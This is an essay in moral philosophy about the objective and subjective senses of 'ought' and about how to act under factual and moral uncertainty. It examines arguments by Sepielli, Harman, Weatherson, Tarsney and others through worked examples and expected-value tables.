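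Objectivists usually reply that Jill would be blameworthy for prescribing B or C, even though one of them is what she ought to prescribe. Kiesewetter answers that this does not explain how she could guide herself to A. That seems right, but it is a problem only for someone who thinks the objective "ought" must govern her intentions in every case, and Sepielli does not think so.

### The argument from guidance

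Perspectivists have a more general argument, which Way and Whiting set out in three steps:

1. Someone ought to do an action only if she is able to do it for the right reasons, which are the ones that explain why she ought to.
2. She is able to act for these reasons only if they lie within her perspective.
3. Therefore, whenever someone ought to do something, the reasons that explain why lie within her perspective.

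They object that "able" has two meanings. A tennis player on a plane, with her racket in the hold, has the general ability to serve but not the specific ability to serve there and then. Step 2 is false of general ability, because a person can be generally able to act on a kind of fact that she does not know. Step 2 is plausible only of specific ability, so step 1 must concern specific ability too. But the familiar idea that reasons must be able to move us supports step 1 only as a claim about general ability, which objectivists can accept.

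Lord defends the stronger claim by arguing that if someone ought to do something, she must be able to deserve credit for doing it. Way and Whiting reply with the case of another doctor, who knows that one drug would save her patient and that a second would only relieve the patient's suffering. She is unable to give the first drug but doesn't know this. Since nobody ought to do what they cannot do, the doctor ought to give the second. But if she gives it while believing that she could save the patient's life, she seems callous and deserves no credit. Lord cannot answer by rejecting the principle that "ought" implies "can", because step 1 entails it.

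He could say that the doctor ought to *try* to give the first drug. Way and Whiting answer that she might be unable even to try. They also suppose that giving the first drug is worth 1 and giving the second .8, and that, given what she knows, the probability that she can give the first is only .7. Trying to give the second then has the higher expected value, at .8 against .7, but they think it would still be callous if she reasonably believed she could give the first. This version is less convincing, since a doctor who chose the second drug because she was aware of the 30 per cent risk of failure would be cautious rather than callous. The example works only if her belief that she can give the first drug keeps her from considering that risk.

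*Inability, perspective, and the deliberative ought* acknowledges the damage done by cases in which people don't know of their own inability, but still defends the perspectivist appeal to guidance by examining what the deliberative question presupposes. Sepielli can stay out of this dispute because he claims only that someone who is consciously uncertain needs a subjective "ought" to guide her, not that people can always do what they ought to do for the right reasons.

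Fox tries to refute objectivism with a much weaker assumption, that a moral theory can *sometimes* correctly guide an action. He argues that objectivists about action should also be objectivists about belief, and so think that people may believe a claim if and only if it is true. Evidence then makes no difference to what anyone may believe, and the only reason to believe a claim is its truth. But nobody believes a moral claim because it is true. Someone who finds it self-evident that killing for fun is permissible may have formed that belief in the same way that other people came to believe it is wrong. Since his belief is false, he cannot hold it because it is true, and presumably the others don't hold theirs for that reason either. On Fox's account, a theory correctly guides someone only if her beliefs about decisive reasons are based on what the theory counts as the right reasons. If objectivism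 is true, nobody can meet this condition, so a moral theory can never correctly guide an action.

This argument has a gap, because on the objectivist view, whatever makes a claim true also affects whether people may believe it. Suppose Kant's categorical imperative, his supreme principle of morality, forbids breaking promises. That would make a promise to repay a friend a decisive reason to repay her, and a person can believe that the promise is decisive because the imperative forbids breaking it. Fox himself uses this as an example of the right kind of reason when he explains guidance. A Divider could also avoid the argument by distinguishing what people objectively ought to believe from what they subjectively ought to believe. Sepielli observes that philosophers draw this kind of distinction less often in the theory of knowledge than in ethics, but nothing prevents them from drawing it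 there.

### Guidance by two "oughts"

Sepielli thinks that the facts about guidance favour the Dividers at first sight. People use the objective "ought" when they are certain of the relevant facts and a subjective one when they are uncertain, so both belong to practical thought. Debaters can reply that this doesn't establish two kinds of obligation or wrongness, since an agent could guide all her actions with two senses of "ought" without supposing that such kinds exist. Sepielli accepts that this is a reasonable position.

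An objectivist might go further and say that uncertain people need only objective notions and the idea of trying. An investor can ask which strategy is her best try at making money without any concept of "subjective money". Likewise, Jill could ask which drug is her best try at doing what she has objective reason to do, without a subjective "ought". Sepielli replies that this is the same as asking what she subjectively ought to do, because he defines the subjective "ought" in terms of such tries. The two sides therefore agree about what Jill asks herself but disagree about whether the answer should be called an "ought". Wodak's objection that a try does not count in favour of anything concerns this disagreement.

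Debaters can also accept that people cannot do without a subjective "ought" but deny that anything corresponds to it. A sceptic about free will can likewise agree with Kant that we cannot help acting under the idea that we are free, without concluding that we *are* free. Sepielli notes that this reply works equally well against Debaters who defend their single "ought" as indispensable. Even as a fiction, he thinks, a subjective "ought" would be useful, since uncertain people can purposefully act in line with their objective reasons only by thinking in terms of one. He also doubts that it is a fiction, because people commonly think that it is wrong to act recklessly, and it would be strange to deny that some actions are better tries than others. Wodak, however, can accept that there are best tries without accepting that they have any authority.

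### Conflicts between two "oughts"

Sepielli agrees that the objective and subjective "ought" can favour different actions in reality, but he denies that they can conflict in practice from the agent's own point of view. Such a conflict might seem to require a third "ought" to settle it. If she is sure what she objectively ought to do, she need not ask what she subjectively ought to do, and if she did, she could not coherently give a different answer. If she is unsure, no objective judgment competes with her subjective one. He calls subjective reasons "transparent" to objective ones, much as the belief that it is raining is transparent to whether it is raining, in that a person doesn't weigh what she believes against how things are.

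Jill seems to be a counterexample, because she is uncertain about B and C but certain that she objectively ought not to prescribe A. She also judges that she subjectively ought to prescribe A. The following values, chosen only for illustration, show her position:

| Action | If B is the cure | If C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribe A | 90 | 90 |
| Prescribe B | 100 | −10,000 |
| Prescribe C | −10,000 | 100 |

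Sepielli replies that when Jill judges that she subjectively ought to prescribe A, she has already taken into account that A is certainly not best for John. Her objective judgment still has some force, but not enough to leave open a further question about what to do. He supports this partly by introspection, which will not persuade a Debater who feels the conflict.

The table supports a better defence. In his 2014 essay, Sepielli said that a doctor's certainty can guide her away from giving a child turpentine. That doesn't show that Jill's certainty that A is not best should guide her away from A. Turpentine would be worse than A whichever drug is the cure, but nothing in the table is better than A in both columns. Jill therefore knows that a better option exists, but there is no particular alternative that she is certain she should prefer, so her certainty doesn't settle what she should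 do instead.

Dorsey (2012), a Divider, reaches a similar answer in *Objective Morality, Subjective Morality and the Explanatory Question*. In his example, ten miners are all in one of two shafts, and rescuers don't know which. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. Dorsey multiplies the objective weight of each reason by the agent's credence that it holds. If saving all ten has a weight of 1, blocking either shaft scores .5 × 1 = .5. He gives losing only one miner a weight of .9 and a credence of .9, so blocking neither scores .81. A conscientious person would therefore block neither shaft, even though she knows this is objectively wrong.

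Many philosophers find it hard to accept that a conscientious person would knowingly do wrong. Dorsey quotes Bykvist's reply that such a person should care about how serious the wrongs are. In the table, prescribing A is 10 worse than the best result, while choosing the wrong one of B and C would be 10,090 worse than A.

Sepielli also compares Jill's choice to a problem of distribution, following Broome. Suppose the columns stand for two people instead of two possibilities. A is then nobody's first choice, since each person would do slightly better under an option that is catastrophic for the other. A may still be the just distribution, and once we judge that it is, we don't go on to ask whether to follow justice or somebody's first choice.

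The comparison shows that it makes sense to choose an option that isn't ranked first from any single point of view. But the objective "ought" is meant to tell people what to do, and a person's favourite distribution isn't. Also, both people in the comparison are real, while only one of Jill's two possibilities is. A Debater who thinks that the objective "ought" settles what to do will not accept that it resembles one person's preference.

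A perspectivist could even take Sepielli's defence as support for their view. If the objective "ought" never overrides the subjective one from the agent's point of view, the subjective "ought" looks like the single deciding "ought" that perspectivists wanted. Unlike theirs, though, Sepielli's "ought" for guidance is relative to epistemic probability, which expresses the speaker's credences. An adviser who knows that C is the cure can tell Jill that she ought to prescribe it. Kiesewetter admits that such advice is a serious challenge for perspectivists, who make what Jill ought to do depend on her evidence. But he complains that accounts on which "ought" depends on the speaker allow many incompatible truths about what one person ought to do at one time. Sepielli's account seems open to the same complaint.

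### Is the dispute merely verbal?

Dividers often suspect that objectivists and subjectivists are talking past each other, using "ought" in different senses. But the participants are competent speakers, practised at noticing such confusions, and they don't think they have fallen into one. Sepielli takes this as some evidence against the Dividers' suspicion. A Divider could answer that the two sides really disagree about which sense matters more, or about which sense "obligation" stands for. But the Debaters presumably know of these explanations, and it isn't clear that they would accept them.

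Perhaps the disagreement is genuine but nobody can find out who is right. The philosopher Karen Bennett has argued this about some disputes over what exists, in which each side can accommodate the other's evidence. To argue the same about "ought", a Divider would have to explain why the arguments here are weaker than those between utilitarians and deontologists, whose debate almost everyone regards as substantive. Yet neither side's arguments seem unusually weak. Objectivists argue that if "ought" were subjective, our obligations would change whenever new evidence came in, and subjectivists appeal to cases like Jill's.

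Alternatively, there may be no right answer. A sceptic could say that a doctor simply does right in prescribing a drug that she knows will cure her patient, but that there is no fact about rightness when beliefs, evidence and reality diverge. This view would preserve ordinary moral judgments in the easy cases, but the sceptic could say about the 49ers only what Dividers already say.

Sepielli gives most attention to the suggestion that people could choose either concept without losing anything. Even if there is a fact about whether a vodka martini is a martini, we could start using the word for a slightly broader class of drinks and be no worse off. The philosopher Ted Sider thinks that some concepts match the fundamental structure of the world, or "carve nature at the joints", and that people miss something if they do without them. If moral rightness isn't such a concept, subjectivists could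 give objectivists the word "right" and use another concept. In biology, by contrast, it would be absurd to settle a dispute by giving up the concept of the Golgi apparatus, a structure inside cells.

A pragmatist asks instead whether giving up the concept would make it harder for people to pursue good and avoid bad. Rightness seems to pass this test easily, since nobody who values human life would want to guide their actions by a concept that applied to killing for thrills. Sepielli replies on the Divider's behalf that people will follow objective norms when certain and subjective ones when uncertain, whichever concept they call "rightness", so the choice of concept makes no difference to what they do. This reply is persuasive only if his account of guidance is correct, and only for decisions about one's own present actions.

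### Apology, compensation and intervention

Debaters have a stronger case when the judgment concerns other people or the past. An agent's present beliefs always match the facts as she sees them, but another person's beliefs, or her own from last year, may not. Someone who thinks she acted wrongly may apologize or offer compensation, and someone who thinks another person is wrong to use force may intervene. An objectivist and a subjectivist about rightness could act differently in these cases, even if they deliberate about their own next steps in the same way. Sepielli allows the Debater to claim that rightness as such, rather than either of the Dividers' two senses, determines when apology or intervention is appropriate.

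Dorsey gives an example of how a Divider might answer. A court punishes Dave for murder because of trustworthy witnesses and strong physical evidence, and later learns that another man framed him. Dorsey thinks that those responsible for the punishment would say they had done the wrong thing but would be unlikely to blame themselves. For him, the question "Did I do the right thing?" is about objective obligations, while subjective obligations are relevant to blame and character. Dave's claim to compensation would plausibly depend on his innocence, not on how good the evidence against him was.

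It also seems that people may sometimes stop someone from doing something that isn't wrong. Bruno (2025), in *Perspectivism and Rights*, considers someone whose apparently harmless action is about to cause serious harm through an unforeseeable fluke. On the perspectivist view, it isn't wrong for her to act, yet others may stop her in reasonable ways. But Bruno argues that perspectivism appears unable to account for rights that everyone holds, and suggests that perspectivists treat the corresponding obligations as only prima facie normative. If the victim has a right against the harm but the agent does no wrong, then whether her action is wrong will not settle what others may do to prevent the harm.

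The Dividers reply that we can ask directly whom we ought to compensate and when we ought to use force, in the senses of "ought" that guide action. We could then answer these questions without first settling what is right as such. Sepielli compares this reply to that of someone impatient with the free will debate, who stops asking whether people are free and asks instead whom we should punish and blame. He leaves the dispute there because what makes punishment, apology or intervention appropriate is a question for moral theory and cannot be settled by an account of guidance.

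## When the uncertainty is about morality itself

The donor torn between Oxfam, Greenpeace and PlanUSA may have been unsure what each charity would do with the millionaire's $1,000. But she could have known exactly what each would do and been unsure whether protecting forests matters as much as feeding people. Sepielli's argument from divided feeling applies in both cases, because its premises concern conscious uncertainty about what she has objective reason to do, and moral doubts can produce this as easily as factual ones. So if the argument is sound, she cannot act directly on her credences in rival moral theories either. She first needs a judgment about her best try, given how probable each theory is.

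Philosophers have proposed different rules for reaching that judgment. One is to act on the theory most likely to be correct. Another is moral hedging, which means acting on a less likely theory if much more is at stake according to it. Hedging requires comparing the stakes across theories, and it is hard to see how. If pushing one person in front of a train would save five others, a utilitarian thinks it wrong not to push and a Kantian thinks it wrong to push, but it isn't clear which of them sees the greater wrong. Someone who is also unsure which rule to use needs a further judgment about how to handle that uncertainty.

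### The father and the driving lessons

Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, argues that the first extension, from facts to moral theories, is a mistake. In her main example, Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent confident that he ought to teach her, but he has been listening to speeches about the proper place of women and is 10 per cent confident that teaching a woman to drive is a grave wrong. Suppose refusing has a value of −10 if the liberal view is correct, and teaching her has a value of −1,000 if the conservative view is. The expected value of refusing is .9 × (−10) = −9, and that of teaching her is .1 × (−1,000) = −100. Refusing has the higher expected value, so Bob will refuse if he hedges. Harman thinks he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent a refusal even if she knew he was avoiding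 a moral risk.

Harman compares Bob with Barbara, a police officer who has promised to practise at a shooting range and is 10 per cent confident that a cleaner is behind the targets. Barbara should not shoot, but Harman thinks this is because she might kill someone, not because she might do something wrong. On Harman's view, which she calls actualism, what someone subjectively ought to do usually depends on their non-moral beliefs and on the moral theory that is actually true. Bob has no relevant doubts about the non-moral facts. He knows that he would treat Sue worse than her brother because she is a woman.

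Harman's main argument concerns blame. Anne gives her husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, but it is poison. She isn't to blame for poisoning him, because she did what she subjectively ought to have done. If the subjective "ought" depended on people's moral credences, a Mafia member who was certain that loyalty required him to kill innocent people would be equally blameless for killing them. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, because he knows that he is killing innocent people.

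Sepielli replies that the "ought" he cares about depends on epistemic probabilities, and that anyone who states such a probability expresses her own credences. He puts the epistemic probability of the conservative view at about zero, because he thinks morality concerns such things as pain and autonomy, not anyone's "proper role". So he can agree that the father ought to teach his daughter. He treats Cain, who divides all his credence among evil moral theories, in the same way, since Cain will be wrong when he calls those theories probable. Sepielli suggests that moral beliefs may excuse people from blame to the extent that the beliefs fit the epistemic probabilities. Even then, the father's mistake is a failure of character, whereas accepting a subtly inconsistent theory about pleasure and autonomy is a failure of cleverness.

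It is less clear that this "ought" can guide Bob. He thinks, "There's a chance that teaching her is gravely wrong, so I ought not to." This judgment can guide him although it is false, as a false belief about a timetable can guide a traveller to the airport at the wrong hour. But the true judgment, that he ought to teach Sue, cannot guide him while he rejects it. Sepielli objects to actualism because it leaves a morally uncertain person unsure what to do. But Sepielli's own verdict is no more useful to Bob, who doesn't share his confidence that the conservative view is false.

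The verdict also conflicts with Sepielli's condition that an action is someone's best try only if he is sure that it is. Bob isn't sure that teaching Sue is his best try, so by this condition it is neither his best try nor what he subjectively ought to do. Sepielli could restrict the condition to what people can sincerely judge about their own choices. That would save the verdict on Bob, but the "ought" that is true of him would no longer be connected to anything he could act on.

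Harman expects her opponents to protest that they are using a different "ought", one defined relative to moral beliefs. She answers that if this "ought" takes all of Bob's beliefs into account, it is false that he ought to refuse. Mary, for example, believes that a bad way of reasoning is good, but her belief doesn't mean that she should reason that way. If the "ought" takes only Bob's moral beliefs into account, the claim may be true, but it is uninteresting. For example, Nora knows that scientists agree that the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and she knows that Tom says it isn't. Considering only what Tom says, she ought to agree with him, but there is no reason to care about that "ought".

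Sepielli accepts this about Nora and adds an example in which a friend dares her to get a tattoo. If only the reasons in favour count, she ought to get it, and this "ought" is uninteresting too. But he thinks an "ought" based on the probabilities of moral theories is more important, because those probabilities determine the best try for someone who doesn't know which theory is correct. He also expects that when his critics are consciously unsure about a serious moral question, they consider the chance that each view is right and look for a good way to take it into account. If so, they treat the idea of a best try as important in practice.

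Harman could reply that people who do this are making a mistake. But her dilemma does not quite fit Sepielli's "ought". He notes that someone who is unsure about utilitarianism also needs to know how likely each action is to maximise well-being. The "ought" that guides this person therefore depends on factual as well as moral probabilities, but not on everything the person believes.

### Solomon and Norman

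In *What to Do When You Don't Know What to Do When You…*, Sepielli (2014) imagines that Solomon must decide whether to jail a murderer, Norman. Jailing him would serve none of the forward-looking aims of punishment. Solomon thinks retribution is probably a sufficient reason to jail him, though a weak one. But retribution may be no reason at all, in which case he would be locking Norman up for nothing. He consults a book on moral uncertainty whose author recommends hedging, which here means freeing Norman. Solomon thinks hedging is crazy, decides that it is rational to do whatever is most likely to be right, and jails Norman.

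The book's author could reply that Solomon acted irrationally because her theory is true whether he believes it or not, but that would ignore his perspective, and she wrote the book for people who don't know the moral truth. In The Philosophers' Magazine, Sepielli makes a similar point about Tim, a philosopher who recommends a rule for handling moral uncertainty and then learns that his listener doubts the rule too. If Tim just repeats the rule, he might as well have said at the start that morality already settles what to do. If he offers a second rule for choosing between rules, his two pieces of advice may be inconsistent.

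Sepielli's solution is to distinguish several orders of the subjective "ought". Applied to Solomon, and numbered as in Sepielli's 2017 paper, they work as follows:

| Order | What it depends on | What Solomon ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| First | Probabilities of ordinary facts, and the true moral theory | Jail Norman if retribution really is a sufficient reason |
| Second | Probabilities of moral theories | Free Norman, if hedging is the correct rule |
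| Third | Probabilities of rules for handling moral uncertainty | Jail Norman, relative to Solomon's own credences |

These verdicts are no more inconsistent than saying that James objectively ought not to take the pill but subjectively ought to. Sepielli also holds that the orders are incommensurable, so there is nothing Solomon subjectively ought to do *overall*. He is inspired by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that we should not put two kinds of value on a common scale unless we have a practical need to. Sepielli thinks the person deciding never needs to compare the orders on such a scale, because each is transparent to the one below it, as the subjective "ought" is to the objective one.

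The same distinction lets him say that Mary's reasoning is bad at the first order, although her conclusion is rational at the second. It also means that nobody can say whether Solomon acted rationally, all things considered. Solomon may not miss that verdict while deciding, but an appeal judge reviewing the sentence might, and so might Solomon if he later accepts hedging and wonders whether he owes Norman an apology.

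The distinction also fits awkwardly with Sepielli's reply to Harman. The third-order verdict that Solomon ought to jail Norman is relative to Solomon's credences. If the book's author assesses the epistemic probabilities for herself, she will say that hedging is very probably correct and that Solomon ought to free Norman at the third order too. This removes the conflict, but it also removes the allowance for Solomon's perspective that made the higher orders attractive.

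### Uncertainty all the way up

If nobody can be guided by a norm while consciously unsure of it, someone who is unsure at every order cannot be guided by any norm. In *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, Sepielli counts uncertainty at higher levels among the three most serious worries about treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. Hardly anyone is certain of a moral theory, let alone of an eighth-order norm. The regress also threatens his general case for the subjective "ought", since he defends it as something people need to guide their actions.

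Sepielli's simplest response is that *conscious* uncertainty runs out. People do not stand paralysed until they are certain what they "242nd-order subjectively ought to do". He is not satisfied with this response, because of cases like that of a doctor whose doubts about a child's medicine vanish after a swig of coffee. The coffee would turn prescribing the medicine from a leap of faith into guided action without making it any less reckless. Sepielli sees that this undermines his larger argument. If guided action is no better than a leap of faith, needing subjective "oughts" to guide action is no reason to value them.

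He also argues that a person may become certain what to do without becoming certain of any rule. Suppose another judge takes over Norman's case. She has a credence of .2 in the rule of following the most probable theory, which favours jail, and .8 in hedging, which favours release. She is also unsure how to choose between these rules. If she follows the more probable rule, she will release Norman. If she hedges between the rules, she has to compare what is at stake on each. Sepielli assumes that the stakes are equal, so that each rule gives the action it favours a value of 10 and the other action −10. The expected values are then:

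- Jail: .2 × 10 + .8 × (−10) = −6
- Release: .2 × (−10) + .8 × 10 = 6

Both approaches favour release, so she can be sure this is her best try. The result depends on the equal stakes. If the less probable rule gave values of 50 and −50 instead, jail would score 2 and release −2, and the two approaches would disagree. Sepielli admits that agreement is also harder to reach with more actions and more finely divided theories, but he thinks people usually deliberate in coarse terms, such as whether to eat meat. Even if the rules never agree on one best action, they may agree that some actions are better than others, which gives partial guidance.

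Tarsney discusses a more general result from Trammell (2021), which guarantees agreement under three conditions. The person must give credence to only finitely many norms at each order, every norm must score all the options on a shared scale, and each option's score must fall strictly between the highest and lowest scores it receives at the order below, unless those are equal. Even then, agreement may come only after infinitely many orders. Following the most probable theory breaks the third condition because it adopts one theory's score unchanged. This rule appears at both levels of Sepielli's example, so the theorem does not cover it, and the judge reaches agreement only because of the particular numbers.

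Finally, Sepielli responds that reflection postpones recklessness but cannot eliminate it. Someone who has noticed several plausible rules for handling moral uncertainty does better to take them all into account than to act on one as if the others had no chance of being right. Sepielli thinks she should also examine the arguments for them, because he sees no relevant difference between moral reasoning and gathering evidence. He cites the statistician I. J. Good, who showed in 1967 that more evidence is almost always worth having. He is less sure why someone should start thinking about these rules at all, though he points out that his readers already have.

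This response gives the doctor a reason to think further before she prescribes, but Good's result concerns evidence that can be collected without delay or any other loss, and a sick child may not be able to wait. Sepielli says the response is at an early stage.

Sepielli's claim that an action is my best try only if I am sure it is makes the regress harder to answer. If "sure" means dispositionally certain, almost nobody ever has a best try, so almost nobody subjectively ought to do anything. If it means consciously sure, the doctor has no best try while she doubts, though she may gain one by drinking coffee if it makes her sure. If she prescribed the medicine before the coffee, Sepielli could not say that she fell short of her best try. It would be better to drop the condition and say that a person has a best try even when she can't tell what it is, but then someone could fail to be guided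 by what she subjectively ought to do.

### A standard the agent may reject

Weatherson (2014), in *Running Risks Morally*, denies that moral recklessness is wrong. He agrees that Carla would do wrong to put syrup in a fundraiser cake if she thought the bottle might contain arsenic. But Martha has studied the arguments about eating meat and is nearly certain that it is permissible, and in his example she is right. Weatherson thinks she may eat her steak despite her remaining doubt. The doctor's doubt about whether a medicine is safe is more like Carla's than Martha's, so the doctor's case alone cannot show that acting on a doubtful moral theory is reckless.

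Weatherson also attacks a simple principle of caution, that it is wrong to do what might be wrong when another option is definitely permissible. Someone who was certain of this principle, and knew she was almost but not fully certain that eating meat was permissible, would have to conclude that eating meat was wrong. She could never coherently remain unsure, even though the question is hard. Sepielli can avoid this result by distinguishing senses of "wrong". The chance that an action is objectively wrong may make it subjectively wrong, without making it certain that the action is objectively wrong.

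Sepielli has a harder time avoiding Weatherson's point about theories in general. Anyone who theorises about what people ought to do, Weatherson writes, is "going to impose an external standard on an agent", which she may sincerely reject. He says this is as true of Sepielli's theory as of Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism. Solomon rejects the book's rule as sincerely as other people reject utilitarianism. Weatherson therefore sees no advantage in replacing the true moral theory with a rule for people who doubt it.

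Tarsney agrees that some standard must apply to people whatever they believe about it, but he disagrees about which. His version of the regress, published in 2024, concerns an idealised agent who can reason without limits but doesn't automatically know the moral truth. The target is internalism, the view that a norm of rationality applies to someone only if she has enough confidence in it or in what it implies. Simplified, the argument runs:

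1. An action is rationally permissible for someone only if a true norm permits it and applies to her, given her beliefs.
2. If internalism is true, a norm that permits an action does not apply to someone who gives any credence to a rival norm of the same order that forbids it, unless a true higher-order norm that applies to her also permits it.
3. At every order, she ought to give some credence to a norm that forbids the action.
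4. Therefore, if internalism is true, no action is ever rationally permissible for an ideal reasoner whose beliefs are rational.
5. But such a reasoner can sometimes act rationally, so internalism is false.

Tarsney thinks the conclusion extends to ordinary people, since it would be odd to exempt ideal reasoners from demands that apply to people less able to meet them. An internalist could resist the second premise by allowing people to ignore very small doubts. Sepielli would deny the premise whenever the doubt is merely dispositional. Tarsney replies that on this view people never fully meet the demands of rationality, which is plausible for ordinary people but not for ideal reasoners.

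To stop the regress, Sepielli makes one norm, the enkratic principle, binding regardless of what anyone believes about it. It requires people to respond appropriately to their own beliefs about their objective reasons, which he provisionally interprets as maximising the expected strength of those reasons. What it is rational to do therefore depends on people's beliefs about morality but not on their beliefs about rationality. If the chance of imprisoning a man for nothing outweighs the weak case for retribution, Solomon ought rationally to free Norman, even though he thinks hedging is crazy.

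Tarsney defends this against Harman and Weatherson with a case from the philosopher Podgorski. Someone is evenly divided between two moral theories and can choose a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with two equally likely outcomes:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value if theory 1 is true | 1 | −2 |
| Value if theory 2 is true | −2 | 1 |

On either theory, the gamble has an expected value of .5 × 1 + .5 × (−2) = −.5, so both theories favour the safe option. But suppose that theory 1 is true if and only if outcome 1 will occur, and theory 2 is true if and only if outcome 2 will. The gamble is then certain to be worth 1. Actualism still requires a person to choose the safe option, which she knows to be worse, whereas the enkratic principle favours the gamble. The case is artificial, but it shows that moral and factual probabilities sometimes have to be considered together, which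 actualism does not allow.

Solomon still cannot use Tarsney's principle to guide himself in Sepielli's sense. He rejects hedging, so freeing Norman would make no sense to him, even if it were rational. Sepielli already distinguishes what is rational for a person from what is intelligible to her, so he could accept Tarsney's answer about rationality and keep his own explanation of how people manage to act. But he would then have to give up the idea that people can always guide themselves by what they rationally ought to do under uncertainty.
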